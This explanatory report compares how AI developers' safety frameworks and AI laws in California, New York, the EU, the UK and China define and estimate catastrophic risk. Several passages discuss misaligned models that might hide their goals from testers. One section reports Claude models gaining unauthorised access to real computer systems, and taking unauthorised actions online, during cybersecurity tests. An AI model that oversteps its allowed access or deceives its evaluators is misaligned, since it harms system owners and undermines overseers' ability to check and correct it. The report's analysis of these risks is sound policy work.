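| Unknown, severe misalignment that pervades the model's behaviour | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Misalignment that someone deliberately engineers | Risk is low | No separate claim |

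Two further claims support the whole argument. Anthropic considers its models unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to do harm unnoticed, and its list of threats sufficient. The second claim matters a lot because the total leaves out any threat missing from the list, however probable it is.

Anthropic has the least confidence in its safeguards against pervasive misalignment, so it depends heavily on such misalignment being very unlikely. Purely for illustration, suppose "very unlikely" means 2% and safeguards that are "somewhat likely" to succeed do so 60% of the time. If pervasive misalignment always led to an attempt at catastrophe, the chance of an attempt that safeguards fail to stop would be 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.8%. If "very unlikely" meant 10%, that chance would be 4%.

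Anthropic bases its judgement that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" on four weaker judgements. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests each led it to judge such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with training processes designed to produce misaligned models, and a review of how Anthropic trained the models in question, each led it to the judgement "somewhat unlikely".

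Whether the four lines of evidence add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose "unlikely" means odds of 1 to 4, "somewhat unlikely" means 1 to 2, and an assessor would have started at even odds without any of this evidence. Four independent lines would give odds of 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/64, or a probability of about 1.5%. If all four rested on the same evidence, the assessor could not multiply the odds and would be left with roughly what the strongest line gives alone, a probability of 20%. The right figure is probably somewhere in between. A model that could hide its goals from testers might undermine both the alignment tests and the experience with earlier models, but it might affect the review of the training process less.

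#### Why the rating rose

In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' cyber safeguards were deliberately off, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment gave them internet access. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access.

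Anthropic blamed the incidents on poor operational security and two alignment problems it had described before: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The incidents were evidence that these tendencies could lead a model to break into real systems, though they did not make the imagined catastrophe any larger. Anthropic seems to have changed its view of likelihood, as one would hope after these incidents.

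Anthropic's earlier ratings were all versions of "very low". Anthropic (2025) described the risk from Claude Opus 4 as "very low, but not completely negligible" in a pilot report. It said nearly the same of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and in April it rated Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", so the stated risk rose within the same category. The summary of the June system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 initially gave the alignment risk as "low", but Anthropic (2026) corrected it to "very low" to match the rest of the document. Anthropic raised its rating to "low" seven weeks later.

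Anthropic also renamed the category, which was "Sabotage" in February's Risk Report, so the February and August ratings may not cover the same dangers.

#### What outside reviewers made of the ratings

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers a separate part of the Risk Reports, on AI systems that automate research and development. METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported February's rating of "very low". Claude Opus 4.6 had scored so well on most of the relevant tests that they could show little about its limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Those staff may know a great deal about whether a model could replace a junior researcher, but their answers are only indirect evidence about the risk of a catastrophe.

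METR was more satisfied with the risk level stated in August's report, for which Anthropic gave it extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true, because crossing a capability threshold is a warning that a model could become dangerous, while the risk depends on what happens next.

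The rating that rose had a lighter outside review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

### Comparing a model with its competitors

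A marginal-risk clause lets a developer consider dangers other companies have already created. If attackers can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on one more model may prevent very little harm. The three developers allow this argument in different circumstances.

| Developer | When it can use the comparison | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To adjust its required safeguards, after rigorously confirming that a rival has a High or Critical system without comparable ones | The change must not meaningfully increase overall risk. OpenAI must announce it and stay more protective than the rival |
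| Google | When assessing misuse, and when choosing security for model weights | No special approval; the comparison is one factor in the normal assessment |
| Anthropic | When it judges industry-wide risk to be high and the comparison is part of its case for proceeding | It must discuss competitors, benefits and its public advocacy. Its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if the argument plays a major role |

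Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can ordinarily approve a Risk Report without the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. This rule is useful because it is easy to mistake a model that adds little risk for a safe one.

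OpenAI's conditions require its safeguards to remain "more protective" than a rival's, but they set no minimum margin. If a rival had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could in theory weaken its own a great deal and still meet this condition. The main limit would then have to be the requirement not to meaningfully increase overall risk. OpenAI also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever its Safety Advisory Group judges safeguards, so competitors can affect a decision before anyone invokes the special clause.

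Google is the most permissive of the three about misuse. If another public model has reached the same capability level with weaker safeguards, Google can count this as a reason its own release adds little risk. It does not list competitors' models among the factors for accepting the deployment risks of automated research or misalignment. That makes sense, because a competitor's misaligned model does not make Google's own systems safer to use internally.

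These comparisons use a different baseline from the capability thresholds. OpenAI sets its thresholds against a 2021 baseline and Google against a world without generative AI, so both exclude today's models. Both companies then count those models when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Either company can therefore approve a model that crosses a threshold, on the grounds that it is hardly more dangerous than today's models.

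Marginal estimates can also go out of date quickly. Suppose a rival's unprotected model has raised the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 3%, and a second company's unprotected model would raise it only to 3.1%. The second company can truthfully say that its model adds 0.1 percentage points. If the rival then withdraws its model or adds safeguards, attackers will move to the second company's model, which could then account for nearly the whole 2-point increase. A company that relied on the marginal estimate would have to check it again whenever a competitor withdrew a model or changed its safeguards.

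Anthropic defends its use of comparisons by arguing that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It made this argument in 2026 when it dropped an earlier commitment to reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level regardless of what others did. It still has a stricter rule for when it is ahead. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equivalent, it promises to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and to delay as needed.

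### Should developers estimate the probabilities?

The December 2025 study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises developers for not explicitly estimating the probability and magnitude of harms. It grades companies against other safety-critical industries on how they identify, analyse and treat risks and how they govern the process, and the median grade is about 18%. The study recommends that companies set a numerical limit on the risk they will tolerate, combining probability with magnitude, and then show that their thresholds and safeguards keep the risk below that limit.

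The main reply is that a company can test what a model does, but has no reliable way to measure the probability of an event that has never happened. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which state directly how much risk is too much. A risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model can add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They propose using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

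Translating an acceptable level of risk into a test result is hard. Suppose a company will accept an extra 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a biological attack that kills thousands, and it believes that 20 groups a year might try. The model can then raise each group's chance of success by about 1 in 200,000. No laboratory study could measure such a small change directly. Testers might instead find that novices with the model complete 30% more of the steps in a harmless substitute task. Someone would still have to judge how much that improvement would raise a real group's chance of making, storing and releasing a weapon.

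Capability thresholds don't remove the need to judge probability. A company that sets its threshold at "meaningful" help for a novice has already decided, at least roughly, that less help would leave the risk tolerable. Publishing the estimate would let outsiders challenge it. But a precise figure could look far more reliable than it is, and a company under pressure to release a model could adjust one uncertain input until the estimate fell below the limit. Both worries seem partly justified, which favours publishing ranges and assumptions over a single number.

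*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) shows what a fuller estimate could look like. The researchers built nine models of cyberattacks, broke each attack into steps, and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts and language models simulating experts supplied estimates based on AI systems' test scores. The researchers then ran simulations that drew many possible values for each estimate and combined them into a range of results.

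In an invented example, 50 criminal groups each attack twice a year, succeed 10% of the time and do $20 million of damage per success. The expected damage is 50 × 2 × 0.10 × $20 million = $200 million a year. If an AI model increases the number of groups to 60 and the success rate to 15%, the total rises to $360 million. The higher success rate alone would bring it to $300 million and the additional groups alone to $240 million, so a developer might reasonably decide to work on the success rate first.

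Errors multiply too, so if all four inputs are too low by a factor of two, the total is too low by a factor of sixteen. Independent errors would partly cancel, but experts who read the same reports and test scores may well make the same mistakes.

Anthropic's 2026 argument about misalignment has a similar structure, with separate judgements about whether a danger exists and whether safeguards would stop it, but it states its main claims in words. Replacing these with numerical ranges would be a fairly small change in form, though the ranges would be hard to defend. Cybercriminals attack often enough that analysts can compare a model's predictions with what happens the following year and correct the model. Analysts could model AI sabotage or pandemic terrorism in the same way, but they would have almost no past cases to check the model against.

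## What harms do AI laws count, and how likely must they be?

California and New York define a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage to property. Those figures are far below the thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The EU sets no figure for its largest category of AI risk. None of the three laws gives a probability, so they are hardly more precise about likelihood than the companies are.

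### California's definition, clause by clause

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

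The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will materially contribute to a large enough harm. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
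- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk has to satisfy every part of the definition. The examples below assume that the other parts are met.

| Part of the definition | Example that counts | Example that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people | 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries | 50 deaths |
| More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | $1.2 billion of wrecked equipment | A $5 billion fall in share prices |
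| A single incident | One attack that kills 60 people | 60 unrelated attacks that kill one person each |
| One of three kinds of conduct | A model carries out a cyberattack unsupervised | A model assists hackers who direct every step |

The law counts deaths and serious injuries equally but does not define a serious injury. Property can be tangible or intangible, so destroyed data might count, but a fall in the value of shares does not. The definition also omits lost output. A cyberattack that closed a port for a week and delayed $2 billion of trade without damaging anything might not qualify. OpenAI's "economic damage" covers more kinds of loss but has a far higher threshold.

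The rule on human oversight creates an odd difference between weapons and cyberattacks. A biological attack can count even if people carry out every step, as long as a model gave them expert-level help, but a cyberattack seems to count only if the model acted largely on its own. The definition would probably not cover an attack on a power grid, however many people died, if a criminal gang used a model to find the grid's weaknesses and then carried out the attack itself.

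In the enacted text of SB 53, the casualties or damage must arise from one of three kinds of conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* instead lists the three kinds of conduct as alternatives to the casualties and damage, as if any one item were enough. On that reading, a model that briefly escaped a user's control and harmed nobody would pose a catastrophic risk.

The law also has three exclusions. The first covers lawful activity by the federal government. The second covers harm from the model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The third covers information that the public can already find in much the same form outside the output of a foundation model, the broad type of AI model that includes frontier models. A model that repeats a dangerous technique explained in a textbook therefore does not create a catastrophic risk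 under the law, but the exclusion does not apply if the only other source is a rival's chatbot. This is stricter than Google's approach to misuse, which lets it treat a rival's weakly protected model as a reason that releasing its own model adds little risk.

An earlier version of the bill, which the California State Assembly analysed, set the casualty threshold higher, at more than 100 people. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of the law's definitions, including "frontier model" and "frontier developer", by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. This duty doesn't cover the definition of "catastrophic risk", so nobody has a regular duty to reconsider the thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion.

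### How likely is "foreseeable and material"?

The words "foreseeable" and "material" are the only test of likelihood in the definition, and the law defines neither. Roughly, a foreseeable risk is one that a reasonable developer could anticipate, and a material risk is one big enough to matter.

Whether a risk is material could depend on the size of the harm as well as its probability. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that 51 people die is 0.0051 expected deaths a year, which a developer might call immaterial. The same chance of an attack that kills 3 million people is 300 expected deaths a year. US courts similarly weigh probability against magnitude when they decide whether an uncertain event is material to investors. A court could do the same under SB 53, but the definition doesn't require it to.

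"Materially contribute" is a separate test that concerns causation. If terrorists already had a working weapon and used a chatbot only to translate a shipping label, the attack might have been very likely, but the model would have contributed almost nothing to it.

New York's RAISE Act originally had a stricter test. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. In everyday English, "probable" means more likely than not, and few catastrophic risks would pass that test. A 5% chance of an attack that kills thousands would be alarming, but it would not be probable. A risk can be foreseeable and material even if its probability is well below 50%.

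Vague wording is defensible because a numerical cut-off would require estimates that nobody can yet make reliably. But two developers with the same evidence can disagree about whether a risk is material, and the one that decides it isn't can leave it out of its assessments. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

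The law requires a large developer to describe how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and reviews them before release or extensive internal use, but it does not set an acceptable level of risk. A company could publish a risk tolerance that most people would find alarming and still comply, provided it followed its own framework.

### What developers have to report

California counts much smaller harms once something has gone wrong. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

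- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Tests designed to bring out this behaviour do not count.

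One injured person is enough for the first and third, even if the injury isn't serious. Deception is reportable if it makes a later catastrophe more likely, even if it hurts no one.

The law's list of critical safety incidents does not include breaking into computer systems. A model could enter another company's network without permission, as Claude models did during the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic described in 2026. This would count as a critical safety incident only if someone was hurt, the damage was catastrophic or the model had deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

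Developers must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline therefore depends partly on how soon the harm could occur, which is not part of the definition of catastrophic risk.

SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice, once for its whistleblower protections and once for incident reporting. Only the whistleblower definition includes a theft of model weights that damages property without injuring anyone.

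### New York's version

New York rewrote the RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same casualty and damage figures, three kinds of conduct and exclusions as California's law, and also describes the risk as "foreseeable and material". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) lists the new article as taking effect on 1 January 2027. Before the rewrite, the Future of Privacy Forum found in its *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) that California's definition of catastrophic risk was wider than New York's.

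The remaining differences are mostly about enforcement. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Penalties in New York can reach $3 million for repeat violations. The state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the department may pass them to other agencies, including the attorney general.

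More governments may adopt similar rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, found that modest state laws based on industry practice had passed while more demanding bills had failed. It suggests that these efforts could serve as a model for a federal law. If Congress copied the California definition, its figure of 50 people would apply nationwide.

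### What the EU counts

The EU AI Act uses the standards bodies' general definition of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the Act's definitions, has a narrower term, "systemic risk", for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. A systemic risk has three features:

- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
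- It has a significant impact on the EU market. This can be because of the models' reach, or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale across the value chain, from the model's developer to the businesses that build on it and their customers.

This definition includes breadth twice, as reach and as spread at scale, but sets no minimum number of people. It also sets no minimum intensity, so a mild harm to 100 million people might qualify. Its likelihood test is "reasonably foreseeable", which is about as loose as California's.

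Because the definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, the category changes as technology improves. Suppose a model from 2025 can help a novice make a weapon, and by 2028 newer models are far ahead of it. Read literally, the definition might no longer cover the old model's risk, although the model would be as dangerous as before. The Act reduces this problem by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used enough computing power, since that amount stays the same as the model ages.

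A "serious incident" can be much smaller. The term covers any incident or malfunction in which an AI system causes one of these harms, even indirectly:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A harm needs only one victim to count. A two-day blackout might not count as a disruption of infrastructure if engineers fully restored the power, but the death of one hospital patient during the blackout would count.

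#### Intensity and breadth as separate criteria

The EU's AI Act separates intensity from breadth most clearly in its rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission can add uses to the list in Annex III, and *Article 7* sets out the criteria it must consider. One is the potential extent of the harm, particularly "its intensity and its ability to affect multiple persons".

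The same criterion includes whether a harm falls disproportionately on a particular group. Suppose two hiring tools each wrongly reject 1,000 qualified people. The first makes its mistakes at random, while most of the people the second wrongly rejects are disabled. The harms may be equal in intensity and breadth, but Article 7 gives the Commission a reason to treat the second as worse.

Under a separate criterion for likelihood, the Commission considers whether a use has already caused harm or raised "significant concerns" about the likelihood of harm, for example through reports to national authorities. This works well for a hiring tool that makes thousands of decisions a week, because complaints will accumulate if it is unfair, but it would work badly for a pandemic, where the first report might come too late. Article 7 gives no weights or scores for combining the criteria. The European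 Union lists 2 December 2027 as the date the provision starts to apply to Annex III uses.

The EU has also banned some uses outright. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, targets AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. Its introduction mentions the lasting psychological harm to victims and the potential for "abuse at scale", but the ban does not require a minimum number of victims.

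The ban's measure of likelihood is also easier to test than those in the laws on catastrophes. If a company did not design its system to make such images, the ban applies only if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the company lacks adequate safeguards. Testers can repeat a request 500 times and count how often the safeguards fail, but they cannot use repeated trials to measure how likely a pandemic is.

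### How the EU code handles probability

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice gives developers of the most capable models more detailed instructions. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) cautions that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers four kinds of risk in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. For each risk it identifies, a developer goes through these steps:

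1. Estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a verbal rating such as "moderate", a position on a risk matrix, or numerical ranges for the probability and the damage.
2. Define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The tiers may also include estimates of risk.
3. Explain how the tiers show whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin.
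4. Proceed only if each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) notes that the last step applies to development and use as well as release. In this respect the code goes well beyond SB 53, which requires companies to describe their decisions but does not require the risk to be acceptable.

The code requires developers to consider probability in the first step but lets them leave it out of the tiers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises the code as requiring "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk". A developer can meet this requirement with a capability threshold, even though the wording suggests a limit on risk itself.

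Suppose two companies draw a tier at the point where a model gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. One believes that an unprotected model at this tier would raise the yearly chance of an attack by 0.1 percentage points, and the other believes the increase would be 3 points. The tier would not show this thirtyfold difference, and the companies might run the same tests. But the code requires each company to justify its decision, so the difference should appear in their reasoning.

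METR's (2025) example framework, based mainly on the code, also uses capability tiers and attaches safeguards to each. This is probably the easiest way to comply, since companies already had capability thresholds but had much less experience of stating how much risk they would accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, every company scored below 25% for defining its risk tolerance, and the wording was often subjective.

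### OpenAI under two definitions

OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and to summarise publicly how it follows the EU code. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, because the Preparedness Framework reflects the company's own evolving practices.

OpenAI's governance framework covers risks of "greater than 50 fatalities", whereas SB 53 also counts serious injuries. The difference probably has no legal effect, because OpenAI introduces the figure with the word "including" and says elsewhere that the framework covers catastrophic risks as California defines them. But someone who read only OpenAI's figures would think that an attack with 30 deaths and 200 serious injuries was too small to count.

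OpenAI's wording is also broader than California's in that it does not limit the harm to three kinds of conduct. Its cyber category covers models that enable people to carry out attacks as well as models that act alone.

| Would a foreseeable and material risk of this event count? | SB 53 | Figures in OpenAI's governance framework | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a model's expert help, terrorists release a nerve agent that kills 30 people and seriously injures 200 | Yes | No | No |
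| Hackers direct a model through a cyberattack that destroys $3 billion of property | Probably not | Yes | No |
| An unsupervised model carries out the same cyberattack | Yes | Yes | No |
| With a model's expert help, terrorists release a pathogen that kills 5,000 people | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but the governance framework contains none of these estimates. Its three "risk tiers" for each area describe what a model can do. For example, a model reaches Tier 2 for weapons if it meaningfully helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI says the cyber tiers incorporate "risk estimates", but their descriptions give no probabilities.

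Tier 2 for weapons also has essentially the same wording as the High level in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's legal definition starts at a harm with at least 40 times fewer casualties than the framework's, but the company has not set a lower capability threshold for these weapons as a result. This may be reasonable for biology, because help that lets a novice kill 60 people could also let a novice kill thousands.

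When OpenAI decides whether to accept the remaining risk, it considers "the scale and probability of harm" but sets no maximum for either. It has a cautious rule for uncertain cases, and has treated models as crossing a threshold when it had no direct evidence of this but could not rule it out. It must also record why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning outdated.

OpenAI publishes no tiers for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That is plausible for influence campaigns, which depend heavily on how people use a model. But manipulation is one of the four risks that the EU code covers in every case, so OpenAI's published framework looks incomplete on this risk.

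### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic has also separated its legal duties from its own policy. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for that law and other regulations. The company said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and would describe what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law.

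The two documents cover different sets of risks. According to a July 2026 summary by Anthropic, the scaling policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The compliance framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, sabotage, and loss of control. A cyberattack that caused $2 billion of damage could therefore count under the compliance framework without reaching any threshold in the scaling policy.

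There is a good case for keeping a company's voluntary safety policy separate from its legal obligations. If the company could be fined for breaking any ambitious promise in the policy, its lawyers would probably advise it to promise less. A separate policy can also address dangers that lawmakers have not considered.

However, the stronger promises may be harder to enforce. SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to follow its "own frontier AI framework", and Anthropic has designated the compliance framework for that purpose. Breaching only the scaling policy would presumably not bring the same penalty, although a materially misleading statement about managing catastrophic risk still could. The scaling policy might also count as a frontier AI framework, because the law defines the term broadly as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks.

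When Anthropic published the compliance framework, it argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their transparency practices as competition intensified. The law requires a company to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Two months after publishing the framework, Anthropic dropped its commitment to keep its own models' risks acceptable regardless of what competitors did. That commitment was in its voluntary policy, not the compliance framework, so the law may not have required Anthropic to announce the change and give its reasons, as it did.

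## How do governments score impact and likelihood?

The UK government scores the impact and likelihood of the national emergencies it plans for, each from 1 to 5. It assesses AI separately, as a long-term trend that can make many emergencies worse. China grades AI risks directly, but the three criteria it names do not include probability. In the United States, a 2026 proposal calls for an official AI hazard scale modelled on nuclear and biological scales, which also mostly leave out probability. These schemes can rank one harm above another, whereas the definitions in AI laws only separate harms that meet them from harms that don't.

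### How the UK scores an emergency

The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) on 14 July. It is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The government says in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) that the register contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, including floods, terrorist attacks, power cuts and cyberattacks.

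Before officials score a risk, they write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for it, which is the worst plausible version, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Under guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the scenario should be "challenging yet plausible" and based on evidence such as intelligence reports, reliable data or past events. Without a common standard, one department might describe a mild flood while another described a devastating cyberattack, and the scores would mostly reflect how pessimistic each department was.

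The likelihood score covers only this scenario, not every event of the same kind. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which covers an earlier edition, explains that departments estimate the chance that the scenario will occur within a set period. A harsher scenario would normally score higher on impact and lower on likelihood, so whoever writes the scenario has a lot of influence over both scores. Experts from industry, charities, universities and local organisations review the assessments, partly to prevent groupthink.

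#### The likelihood bands

The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two for deliberate attacks, because malicious threats can change much faster. The last two columns of this table convert the official bands into yearly chances, assuming the chance is the same every year.

| Likelihood score | Chance within the period | Yearly chance of an accident or natural hazard | Yearly chance of an attack |
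|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | More than 25% | More than 5.6% | More than 13.4% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1.0–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 1 | Less than 0.2% | Less than 0.04% | Less than 0.1% |

An attack therefore has to be more probable than a natural hazard to get the same score. Suppose a natural pandemic and the deliberate release of a pathogen each have a 2% chance in any year. The chance of the pandemic within five years is 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%, which scores 4. The chance of the attack within two years is 1 − 0.98² = 4.0%, which scores 3. The shorter period makes sense for planning, but a reader comparing the two scores could easily conclude that the attack is less likely.

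#### From seven kinds of impact to one score

Officials consider seven dimensions of impact: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, international order and the environment. For the earlier edition, they scored each dimension from 0 to 5 for its scope, scale and duration, then combined the results. In the 2026 guide, the most severe consequences drive the overall score, which runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), but the guide gives no formula.

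The choice of formula matters when the harm is uneven. Suppose one emergency scores 5 for essential services and 0 in the other six dimensions, while another scores 4 in all seven. If officials use only the highest score, the first emergency gets a 5 and the second a 4. If they took the average instead, the first would get about 0.7 and the second would still get a 4.

It makes sense to focus on the worst consequences because an average could hide a serious need. A town without drinking water needs help even if its economy is unharmed. But an emergency that does serious damage in every dimension may well be worse overall than one that does extreme damage in only one, and a score based on the worst dimension would rank it lower.

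A single dimension can raise a risk's impact score. In the 2026 register, the government raised the score for a water infrastructure failure to 5 after new analysis found much larger effects on essential services than it had expected. This puts the failure in the same square of the risk matrix as a pandemic, with 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, although the two would harm people in very different ways.

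An impact score of 5 therefore combines intensity and breadth. An event can score 5 if it kills more than 1,000 people, the lower limit of the catastrophic band for deaths that the Frontier Model Forum cites. It can also score 5 if a vast number of people lose a service they depend on, even if nobody is gravely injured.

#### Scoring a pandemic

For the pandemic entry, officials imagine a previously unknown pathogen making up to half of the population ill. They rate the impact as catastrophic and put the chance at 5–25% over five years, a likelihood score of 4.

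If half of the UK's roughly 70 million people fell ill and one in 35,000 of those patients died, there would be about 1,000 deaths, roughly where the top band begins. A disease that killed 0.1% of the patients would cause 35,000 deaths, and one that killed 2% would cause 700,000. Both would score 5, because the top band has no upper limit. Giving them the same score probably matters little for emergency planning, since any of these pandemics would need a national response. It would be a more serious flaw in a scheme for frontier AI, where developers want to distinguish an attack that kills thousands from one that kills millions.

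The top band also changes how the register would treat the three hazards introduced earlier, each of which kills an average of 50 people a year. If all three are accidents, they come out as follows:

- Hazard A has a 1% yearly chance of killing 5,000 people. Its chance over five years is 4.9%, so it scores 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood.
- Hazard B kills 50 people a year in separate accidents. No single accident has a national impact, so it would probably not appear in the register at all.
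- Hazard C has a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing 5 million people. It scores 5 for impact and 1 for likelihood, unless officials exclude it as a highly unlikely extreme.

A government that used the scores to set its priorities would put A first.

### Where AI appears in the register

The register distinguishes acute risks, which are sudden events such as a fire or a terrorist attack, from chronic risks, which cause harm gradually over many years. The government classes the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. It assesses chronic risks by a different method in another document, so AI does not appear on the matrix as a separate risk.

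AI can still affect the scores of acute risks. Whenever the government updates the register, the officials responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks, such as AI, appear in that risk, interact with it or make it worse. The guide's example is cyberattacks, which AI can automate, making them faster and letting less skilled people carry them out. An official could reflect this by raising the likelihood score, the impact score or both.

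This arrangement suits the register's purpose. The Cabinet Office describes the underlying assessment as a "cause-agnostic" basis for planning, meaning that planners can use it to prepare for consequences that many different events share. For example, a hospital that loses power in an attack needs a generator whether or not the attacker used AI.

The matrix is much less useful for deciding what to do about a particular model. Suppose AI raises the two-year chance of a major cyberattack from 6% to 12%. The likelihood score stays at 4, so readers can't see that AI has doubled the risk. Developers need to know how much AI adds to the risk when they choose safeguards, but even a higher score wouldn't separate AI's contribution from other causes, such as a hostile state spending more on hackers.

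The UK also has no agreed limit on how much AI risk is acceptable. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a parliamentary report from November, identifies ten gaps in the country's approach to AI safety. The first is headed "Define the harms and acceptable risks".

### China grades the use of AI

China has a scheme specifically for AI, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which replaced version 2.0 (2025) in September 2026. TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, prepared it under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. Both versions grade risk by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of application, and version 3.0 calls for measures that match the grade.

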